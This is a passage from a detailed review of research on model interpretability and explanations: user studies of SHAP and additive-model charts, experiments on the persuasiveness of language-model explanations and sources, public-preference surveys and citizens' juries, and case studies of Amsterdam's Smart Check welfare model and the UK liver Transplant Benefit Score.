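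In the survey, fewer than 6% of respondents could correctly say what the scores on any of the charts meant. About half misunderstood the scores completely, often mistaking a score for the model's prediction or the person's actual income group. Some also took the popularity of SHAP and the additive-model software as evidence that the charts could be trusted.

The survey also offers a rare comparison between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation of a black box. The additive model classified 90.7% of people correctly, and the black box 90.4%. Respondents read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, with less effort and more confidence. When the charts were scrambled, those with the additive model had more doubts about it. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought the models were for deployment.

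A later experiment suggests that such tools can be worse than none. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 people who work with machine learning to answer questions about a dataset and a model. People with charts from an additive model or SHAP spent a fifth as much time on the task as people with ordinary data-analysis tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which let users explore the data and test changes to a case, did not help either and took more mental effort, although the researchers had expected them to make people think harder.

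The researchers attribute this to *bounded rationality*, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. They illustrate it with a model of who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and the user has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. Raising the age to 70 doesn't reverse it for this passenger, who travelled first class. But older passengers were less likely to survive, so a user who glances at the chart for age can easily settle for that answer.

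The evidence on experience is mixed. In the 2020 survey, people with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. In the 2024 experiment, experience did not prevent people from settling for plausible but wrong answers. Both analyses were exploratory, and some of the correlations in 2020 were weak, such as the one between experience and confidence in the explanations (−0.17). One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' saw no warning signs in scrambled charts.

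Clinicians know their field but usually not the model. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians biased models with image explanations, and the explanations did not reliably protect them from the models' bad advice. A doctor may know whether a shaded area of a scan is relevant to a diagnosis, but the shading does not show how the model used that area, as Rudin's two nearly identical maps of the dog illustrate.

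Image explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Some of the first increase may have come from practice, because everyone went through the stages in the same order. In another study in the review, 97 clinicians rated image explanations highly for clarity and trust, but this was a survey and could not show whether the explanations improved their decisions.

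The law students' expertise helped them because the fault was on the screen in words they understood. Clinicians looking at shaded images and data scientists looking at charts had to work out what the display meant before they could use their expertise. The studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a hospital should not assume its staff's training will protect them from being misled, particularly if it has tested the explanations only with the model's developers.

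### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, usually give reasons with their answers. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that these reasons support the answer but do not necessarily describe how the model reached it. These reasons differ in this respect from the explanations in most of the experiments on predictive models. A reader has to judge whether the argument is sound.

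Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to decide whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that other people had written to be hard to check. The first group had no help. The second saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, the third saw ten passages from Wikipedia, the fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and the fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations that argued for opposite verdicts. ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

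| Help | Correct when the single explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations, 73% with passages and 59% without help. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. The wrong verdict may have caused part of this harm. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the study can't separate their effects.

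Kim and colleagues tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from an imaginary language model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw each of these four combinations once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the combinations were assigned to questions at random.

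| Share who gave Theta's answer | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, but the increase for wrong answers was only 4.6 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone could account for it. The participants' ratings were clearer, with the justification scoring about 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. A follow-up question might have exposed Theta's errors, but when Theta was wrong, only 28% of participants wanted to ask one if they saw an explanation, compared with 65% if they saw only the answer.

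Participants in this experiment could agree with an answer without relying on it. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants probably already believed the wrong answer. This may be why, when answers came without explanations, participants agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recorded people's beliefs before and after they received advice from an AI. The 1,192 American participants rated the truth of 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, they saw the AI's verdict and could revise it. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an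 early language model.

People believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, when an AI's wrong verdict came with an explanation than when it came alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Neither high scores on a test of reflective thinking nor low trust in AI reliably protected people.

The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept the best, so a typical explanation from the same model might persuade fewer people. One of their printed examples is also mislabelled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. A participant who learned the truth from that explanation would have counted as deceived. One bad item would not overturn the result, particularly for the headlines, but the team missed this error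 despite checking its materials.

All three experiments used language models that newer ones now outperform. A model that makes fewer mistakes gives users fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining mistakes could be harder to spot.

### Sources that people can check

In Kim's experiment, links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right answers by about 6, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When the answer was wrong, people also spent longer on the question, an average of 1.39 minutes with sources and 0.89 without. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so the benefit might disappear if they were fabricated.

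Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their protection against wrong answers. When Theta was wrong, 76.9% of participants who saw sources and an explanation agreed with it, almost as many as those who saw only the answer. Si's results were similar. When ChatGPT was wrong, people judged 54% of claims correctly with the passages alone and 43% when they also had an explanation. They spent as long on each claim with the explanation as without it.

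As with the two kinds of explanation in the food experiment, which kind of help is better overall depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same with a more accurate version of Theta, they would answer these shares of questions correctly:

| Theta's accuracy | Explanation | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 47.7% | 52.6% |
| 75% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 90% | 72.1% | 69.2% |

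Explanations help people more than sources do when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The same calculation with Si's figures for explanations and passages gives a threshold of about 70%. Both thresholds are rough, partly because Si's groups were small, and the calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad.

*XAI 2.0* recommends giving people explanations for several possible answers, including contradictory ones. Si's participants who saw arguments for both sides scored 56% instead of 35% when the single explanation was wrong, but 73% instead of 87% when it was right. At these rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT could often argue convincingly for the false side. For example, it supported a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by repeating the wrong position for him in the all-time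 rankings.

Sources help in these experiments because people can look up the answers, which they can't do for a forecast such as whether a patient will miss an appointment.

### Why explanations mislead

People may be misled because they take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Eiband's empty text is the most direct test of this, because it contains nothing else that could persuade anyone. Kim's experiment also supports it, since adding an explanation to the same answer increased agreement whether the answer was right or wrong. In comments afterwards, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation.

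But people do pay some attention to content. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations were less credible when the verdict did not follow from the reasons. In Kim's experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. When participants in Si's study resisted a wrong explanation, they most often did so after noticing that it contradicted itself.

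A second possible reason is the *illusion of understanding*, in which people think they understand something better than they do. The data scientists' high confidence and poor grasp of the charts fit this account. However, survey respondents who felt more confident in their understanding did read the charts more accurately (correlation 0.49). The 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues also had no group without charts, so it could not show that the charts caused the overconfidence. To test that, researchers could ask people how well they understand a model, have them explain it in their own words, and then ask again. If the charts had created an illusion, people who had seen them should lower their ratings more than people who had not.

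People may also accept an explanation because it confirms what they already believe. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this best, because they asked the law students what a good model should use before showing them any explanation. Their result is about values as much as beliefs, because students may object to the use of race even if they think it would improve the predictions. The data scientists' comments show how easily people can find a reason for what they see. One respondent thought it made sense that the model predicted higher incomes for widowed people, because they are more likely to inherit assets. The 1990s pneumonia team might have accepted the rule about asthma if anyone had thought of an equally plausible reason for it.

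An experiment could distinguish the first account from the third by giving people the same wrong prediction with an empty explanation, one that fits their stated beliefs, or one that contradicts them. If people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, all three should make them rely on the prediction more than they would with no explanation. If they are looking for confirmation, only the explanation that fits their beliefs should.

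## Surveys and experiments on what the public prefers

Most people affected by a model, such as patients, defendants or job applicants, never use it. A hospital or court might choose an interpretable model simply because these people want one. Researchers have asked members of the public how much they value interpretability and whether they would give up accuracy to get it.

### How much people value interpretability

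*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, none recruited for expertise in AI. In the first, 170 American crowd workers read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each AI to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between an AI that made the decision and one that only advised a person.

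The team repeated the survey with 258 people in the United States and 246 in the United Kingdom, chosen to resemble the population in age, race and gender. The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. In both countries, people rated explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

Many of the high-stakes uses also involved allocating something scarce, so a further study varied stakes and scarcity separately. For example, 84 people rated an AI that allocates vaccines when the disease was mild or dangerous, and when vaccines were plentiful or scarce. Across five such uses, high stakes raised the ratings by 0.85 points and scarcity by 0.49.

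These ratings are good evidence that people want decisions they can understand, but weaker evidence that they want interpretable models. The researchers told participants that "explainable" meant someone could explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms. A black box with a post-hoc explanation might meet that definition. Participants also had nothing to lose by giving a high rating.

### When interpretability costs accuracy

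Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to trade off accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other for one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, 112 crowd workers preferred accuracy, and so did 1,344 people in a sample that resembled the American population. They preferred it more strongly when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions that had made people value explainability more when they didn't have to give up accuracy for it.

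The preference for accuracy was modest. According to the published figures, the average answer in both studies was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many people probably leaned towards interpretability. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny, at 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers acknowledge that their wording may have favoured accuracy, because they defined an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes. Nobody would deploy an AI that is "not at all accurate", whereas the interpretable models in recent comparisons were usually within a percentage point or two of the black boxes.

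Two citizens' juries gave people more time and more realistic options. In February 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied one jury in Manchester and one in Coventry, each with 18 members of the public who broadly matched the English population. The jurors met for five days, received £500 each, questioned expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI. They then voted by secret ballot for one of three systems:

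| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, fully explained | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partly explained | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, not explained | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The fully explained system was an expert system whose reasoning anyone could trace from start to finish. The partly explained one was a random forest, and people would know which inputs mattered to it but not how. The unexplained one was a deep neural network.

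The jurors' reasons suggest that they cared about what a person could do with an explanation. They thought a rejected job applicant could use one to improve and an offender could use one in rehabilitation, but a kidney patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. That argument applies better to a patient who gets the kidney than to one who is passed over and wants to know why. High stakes cannot account for the jurors' preferences, since a court's decision can change a life as much as a surgeon's.

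Jurors also doubted that accuracy meant much in some fields. Several thought that recruitment had no single "best person for the job" for a system to find, and that criminal justice data were subjective or biased. But some jurors hoped an AI would correct the prejudices of individual police officers.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the others, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Fourteen of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the random forest, while those in Manchester split evenly among the three systems.

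The organisers had fixed the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, so jurors could not vote for an interpretable model that was as accurate as the black box. Such a model may be available in criminal justice, where Rudin's three rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. Jurors most wanted explanations in this field, and providing them there may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Doctors and their patients may want different things. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The physicians were not asked to give up accuracy for explainability. But they also had their own reason to want explanations, since they might have to justify the AI's advice to a patient and take the blame if it was wrong.

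### Feeling that one understands

Surveys can easily confuse liking a model with feeling that one understands it, thinking it fair or deciding well with it. For the appointment clinic's points score, each needs its own question or test:

| What researchers want to know | How they could find out |
|---|---|
| Whether patients like the score | Ask whether they would prefer it to the random forest |
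| Whether patients feel they understand it | Ask them to rate their understanding |
| Whether patients think it fair | Ask whether it treats people fairly |
| Whether clerks decide well with it | Count how often they telephone the right patients |

People may want readable models partly because they overestimate how well they understand human decisions. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021), Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge reported five pre-registered experiments with 2,699 participants. They concluded that people resist medical AI partly because it seems to be a black box, and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors decide.

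Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this belief in three settings, with about 400 crowd workers in each. Participants considered either a person or an algorithm doing the same job, and rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the process. They were randomly assigned to give this rating either before or after having to explain the process in detail.

| Decision-maker | Rating before explaining | Rating after explaining |
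|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing a defendant | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing a defendant | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing video interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings for human decision-makers much more than the ratings for algorithms. Most of the apparent advantage of the judge and the radiologist disappeared, though the recruiter kept a lead of 0.8 points. A lower rating does not prove that a participant understood nothing, because people can understand a process and still struggle to put it into words. But that difficulty should affect the ratings for both humans and algorithms, so it does not easily explain why the ratings for humans fell further.

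Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would make it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. After the explaining task, participants' ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told it was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was difficult. The message had no significant effect on the illusion of understanding the algorithm. In another experiment, the illusion of understanding a radiologist shrank when participants first described how they differed from one.

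If this is right, someone who prefers a judge to a black-box model may be choosing another black box. Bonezzi and colleagues warn that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from less accurate people could harm society. Emma Young, who described the research for the British Psychological Society, replied that clear evidence of greater accuracy would do more to convince a sceptical public. There is also a reason to demand more of a model even if it is no more opaque than a judge, because a faulty model can repeat the same error in every court that uses it, while one judge's bad habit affects the defendants in one court.

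In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that believing an explanation of an algorithm was available gave people a false sense of understanding, even if they never read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A clinic might therefore reassure patients by publishing its points score, even if they never looked at it, or by falsely claiming to have published it.

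### Wanting to see a model and then using it less

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 450 students in an operations management class about algorithms that advise managers. About 95% said they would want to know how the algorithm worked. The students then chose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit, and an algorithm always gave them the best possible advice. Those who learned how it worked followed its advice less often than those who did not.

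In a pre-registered experiment with 509 crowd workers, the team tested whether this depended on how simple the algorithm was. Participants saw charts of ten products' past sales, predicted the next period's demand, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. They earned more for accurate forecasts. Everyone received the same algorithmic forecasts, but some participants were told only that an algorithm had produced them, some that they were averages of the last ten periods, and some that they came from a neural network, whose calculations they were shown. Both descriptions were true because the researchers had built two algorithms that gave the same forecasts.

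| | No description | Average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, from 1 to 7 | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight of advice | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| Average error of the final forecast, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The people who felt they understood the algorithm best used it least and made the largest errors. The algorithm's own average error was 66 units, so all three groups would have done better by copying it. *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) is the journal version of this work. An earlier experiment by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, *Keep It Mystic?*, also found that explaining a simple algorithm improved understanding but reduced people's use of its advice and their performance.

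Disappointment may be the cause. Participants who considered the algorithm too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, while those who considered it too complex did not, but this is only a correlation. Simple models do not always put people off. In the third apartment-price experiment, people who could see the model's coefficients gave its advice slightly more weight, perhaps because a weighted sum of bathrooms and floor area looks more like expertise than an average does.

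The forecasting algorithm was also as good as possible, so every departure from it looked like a mistake. If sales had been about to rise sharply, a participant who knew that the algorithm only averaged past sales would have been right to overrule it. The experiment is strong evidence that readability can make people reject good advice, but it could not measure how often readability helps them reject bad advice.

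### Judging a model fair

A simpler model might seem fairer because people can see which facts it uses. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, Lünich and Keller (2024) designed an experiment with decision trees that predict how students will perform at university. They examined how a tree's simplicity and accuracy each affect perceived fairness and *causability*, or how well an explanation lets people grasp the causes of a result. Studying both outcomes is useful because a student may follow every branch of a tree and still think it unfair, for instance if it counts where she went to school.

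In the citizens' juries, jurors considered the more accurate systems fairer in medicine and recruitment, because those systems would give patients equal access to treatment or assess every applicant the same way. In criminal justice, they thought explanations were essential to fairness, and some doubted that any AI should judge whether a person will reoffend.

These opinions cannot show that a model is fair. Patients might consider the clinic's points score fair because its three items look harmless, but it could still underestimate the risk for one ethnic group, as Epic's no-show model did in Texas. People may also object to a model whose errors are evenly spread, because they think it should not use a particular fact at all. An opinion survey is the right way to discover that objection, though people may raise it after seeing only a list of the inputs.

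Trust is also a poor sign that people will decide well. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research at MIT and elsewhere in which people diagnosed diseases with help from a language model. Non-experts tended to trust its advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes.

### Public preference as a reason to deploy

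A hospital could accept all this and still argue that it should use an interpretable model because the public wants one. A practical version of this argument is that patients who refuse a black box don't benefit from its accuracy. To support this, the hospital needs to know what patients do when offered a black box, but most of these studies asked only what people would prefer. Nussberger and colleagues studied attitudes because few people had yet faced a real choice between more and less interpretable systems. The students who said they wanted transparency and then ignored transparent advice suggest that such answers may not predict behaviour.

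Another version of the argument appeals to legitimacy, meaning that people have good reason to accept an institution's authority. Public bodies act on citizens' behalf, so they should give some weight to what citizens want. The juries are better evidence of what citizens want than the online surveys, because jurors heard from both sides and had days to change their minds. But they voted overwhelmingly for the black box in both medical scenarios. Anyone who treats public preference as decisive would have to support deploying black boxes in hospitals whenever they are clearly more accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues similarly argue against a rule entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision.

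People may also accept a model because they falsely believe that they understand it or could look it up. The institution then gains their cooperation without giving them a good reason for it. Officials can also exploit the belief that a model is too complex to understand. Nussberger and colleagues describe a dispute over Covid-19 vaccines in which administrators received priority over frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand, and its simplicity didn't help the health workers until someone disclosed it.

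Consent is a stronger ground for deploying a model than a general preference, but a survey cannot provide it. A patient who learns how two models differ and picks one has consented to its use. Thirty-six jurors cannot consent for her, and a defendant usually has no chance to refuse a model. Even in the stroke scenario, ten jurors thought it very or fairly important for patients to receive an explanation. If people are owed reasons, as Vredenburgh argues, the other jurors could not waive that claim for anyone else.

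An institution may be able to give such people much of what they want without changing the model. The juries' findings informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six kinds of explanation, and only one, the reasons for the decision, depends on how the model works in the particular case. The others cover who is responsible and whom to ask for a human review, what data went into the decision, and what the organisation has done about fairness, safety and the effects on people. A hospital could give patients these five explanations even if it used a black box, and it would still owe patients these explanations if it used a points score.

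## Interpretable models in public use

Welfare offices, hospitals and courts have used interpretable models on real people, and some have released enough information to show what happened. These cases show that an interpretable model can still fail, and how people discovered the failures. They don't establish how often such models fail, because reporters look for failures and developers publicise successes. They also rarely include a comparison with a black box, since few institutions run two models side by side.

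### Why organisations ask for interpretability

In 2020, Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. In most of the deployments they heard about, explanations went to the engineers who had built the model, not to the people it affected. The engineers used them for debugging, for instance to find out why a model kept getting one kind of case wrong. Organisations also wanted explanations to monitor a model after deployment and to pass audits. American regulators expect banks to review their models and document how they work, which gave banks a particular reason to want explanations.

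Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners for a study published the same year. They described interpretability as a matter between the people who build a model, those who try to find its faults, and those who use its output. At the appointment clinic these might be a statistician, a senior nurse and a clerk. All three could discuss a points score, even if the clerk never looked at the weights again.

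Neither study used a random sample, and both relied on what people said about their own work. People who want explanations for debugging may not succeed in debugging with them. The data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues observed noticed fewer than half of the planted problems.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city designed a model called Smart Check to screen applications in place of the caseworker. The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with serious errors.

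*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that Lighthouse Reports obtained through a public records request. It was an explainable boosting machine, the modern form of Caruana's additive model, with 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that might stand in for them. Smart Check sent any application with a risk score above 0.56 to the investigators.

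The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these error figures for that version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
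| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

That choice leaves a gap on another measure. By these figures, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would flag 15/53, or 28%, of the blameless Dutch applicants and 15/40, or 37%, of the blameless non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once. But no model that still makes mistakes can close all of them while the groups differ in this way.

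To correct the bias, the city changed the weight of past cases in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants among those whose files had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among those whose files had not. Most of the gap in wrongful flags disappeared. In internal tests, the model also identified applications worth investigating 20% more accurately than caseworkers did, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the new approach's advantages in a public register of algorithms.

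In the 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking out the files that needed attention. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

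Nobody could have seen the bias from the list of inputs, which did not mention nationality or gender. The city found it by counting errors in each group before and during the pilot. But someone who read about the training data might have predicted that the model would flag too many people. More than half of the past cases used for training were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have prevented the excess flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

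The two accounts disagree about how the model was compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's story says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot. If the second account is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applications may have differed.

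The city's openness did help outsiders. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual files, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned counts of right and wrong flags for applicants grouped in eight ways, including by gender and citizenship. The journalists found that the model was more likely to flag parents wrongly, which the city had not checked. But they needed the error counts to find this, and the city could have produced the same counts for a black box, so its willingness to release results was more useful here than the model's readable form.

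Readability also did not persuade the people it was meant to reassure. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. Its members objected to scoring every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and explaining the scores could not answer that objection.

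In March 2025, Harry Bodaar, a welfare adviser to the city, said that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applications again. Caseworkers screen applications, as they did before the pilot. According to the city's analysis, they wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants more often than others, so the screening remained biased after the pilot ended. The city had promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times.

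### The Transplant Benefit Score

Since March 2018, the British health service has used a score to offer many donated livers to patients anywhere in the country. The score is how long a patient is predicted to live with a particular liver minus how long they are predicted to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score covers livers from donors who died of brain injuries, which make up about half of the total according to the British Liver Trust. Local transplant centres allocate most of the others.

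Whether this model counts as interpretable depends on the reader. A statistician can inspect the weights in its regression equations, which use 28 facts about the donor and the patient. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call the regressions interpretable but say the whole calculation is too complex for doctors or patients to follow in their heads. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations complained that the weight given to each input was unclear.

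The developers tested the score before using it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe building the equations from the national transplant register and then simulating who would have received livers among patients whose records they had set aside. The simulation compared three policies: prioritizing the sickest patients, those who would live longest after a transplant, and those with the largest benefit.

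The trouble over younger patients comes from a limit on how far ahead the model looks. It counts only the first five years after the offer, because longer records were not readily available to the developers. Five years is about 1,826 days. When researchers in Edinburgh ran the score on the records of patients from the Scottish transplant unit, adding typical values for missing details, the medians were:

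| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the standard measures of liver disease. A transplant brings both close to the five-year ceiling, so the score depends almost entirely on how soon the model predicts they would die without one. The score leaves out any years gained beyond the ceiling, though a 30-year-old might gain another 35.

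In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group identified the fault from the description of the score alone. It correctly warned that the limit would understate what young adults stood to gain, but the developers kept the limit.

The size of the effect on patients is still in dispute. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, believed nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. Young people could therefore get a liver through the score, but whether they had a fair chance depends on how many were waiting and how ill they were. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites health service figures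 in which younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

A second fault was not visible in the weights. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that patients with liver cancer rarely received offers through the score in its first three years. These patients were 58% more likely than those with liver disease alone to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting (95% confidence interval 22% to 106%). The researchers then calculated scores for invented patients without cancer and added cancer to their records. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer, because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer.

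This resembles the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma, but reading a single list of weights would not have exposed it. The score used separate sets of equations for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people, and each set could look sensible on its own. Narayanan and colleagues point out that the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

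The regression equations were easy to change once people knew about a fault. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that staff updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, they set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the equations for patients without cancer. Removing a single influence from a neural network would be much harder. The review also describes a failure unrelated to interpretability, in which a September 2019 update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared on the liver list for eight days.

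Patients could learn how their characteristics affected the score without understanding its equations. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, asked the health service about the score and was repeatedly told she would not understand it. She then found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and saw how her age affected the score. A similar calculator could show how age affects a black-box model's output, provided outsiders had access to the model.

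The scheme as a whole may still have saved lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept that it did better than the regional system it replaced, but suspect that some of the gain came from sharing livers nationally. The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted transplants during this period, and without a control group nobody can say how much the score contributed.

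An official review has since recommended major changes. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, reports in its statement *NLOS* that the draft of September 2025 proposed a simpler design, an end to using age as an unadjusted input, a calculator for patients and doctors, and an appeals process. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* at the end of that year that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the letter about cancer, and Lisa Mumford will lead the work of putting the recommendations into practice. NHS Blood and Transplant statisticians have been examining what effect they would have.

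### The Public Safety Assessment

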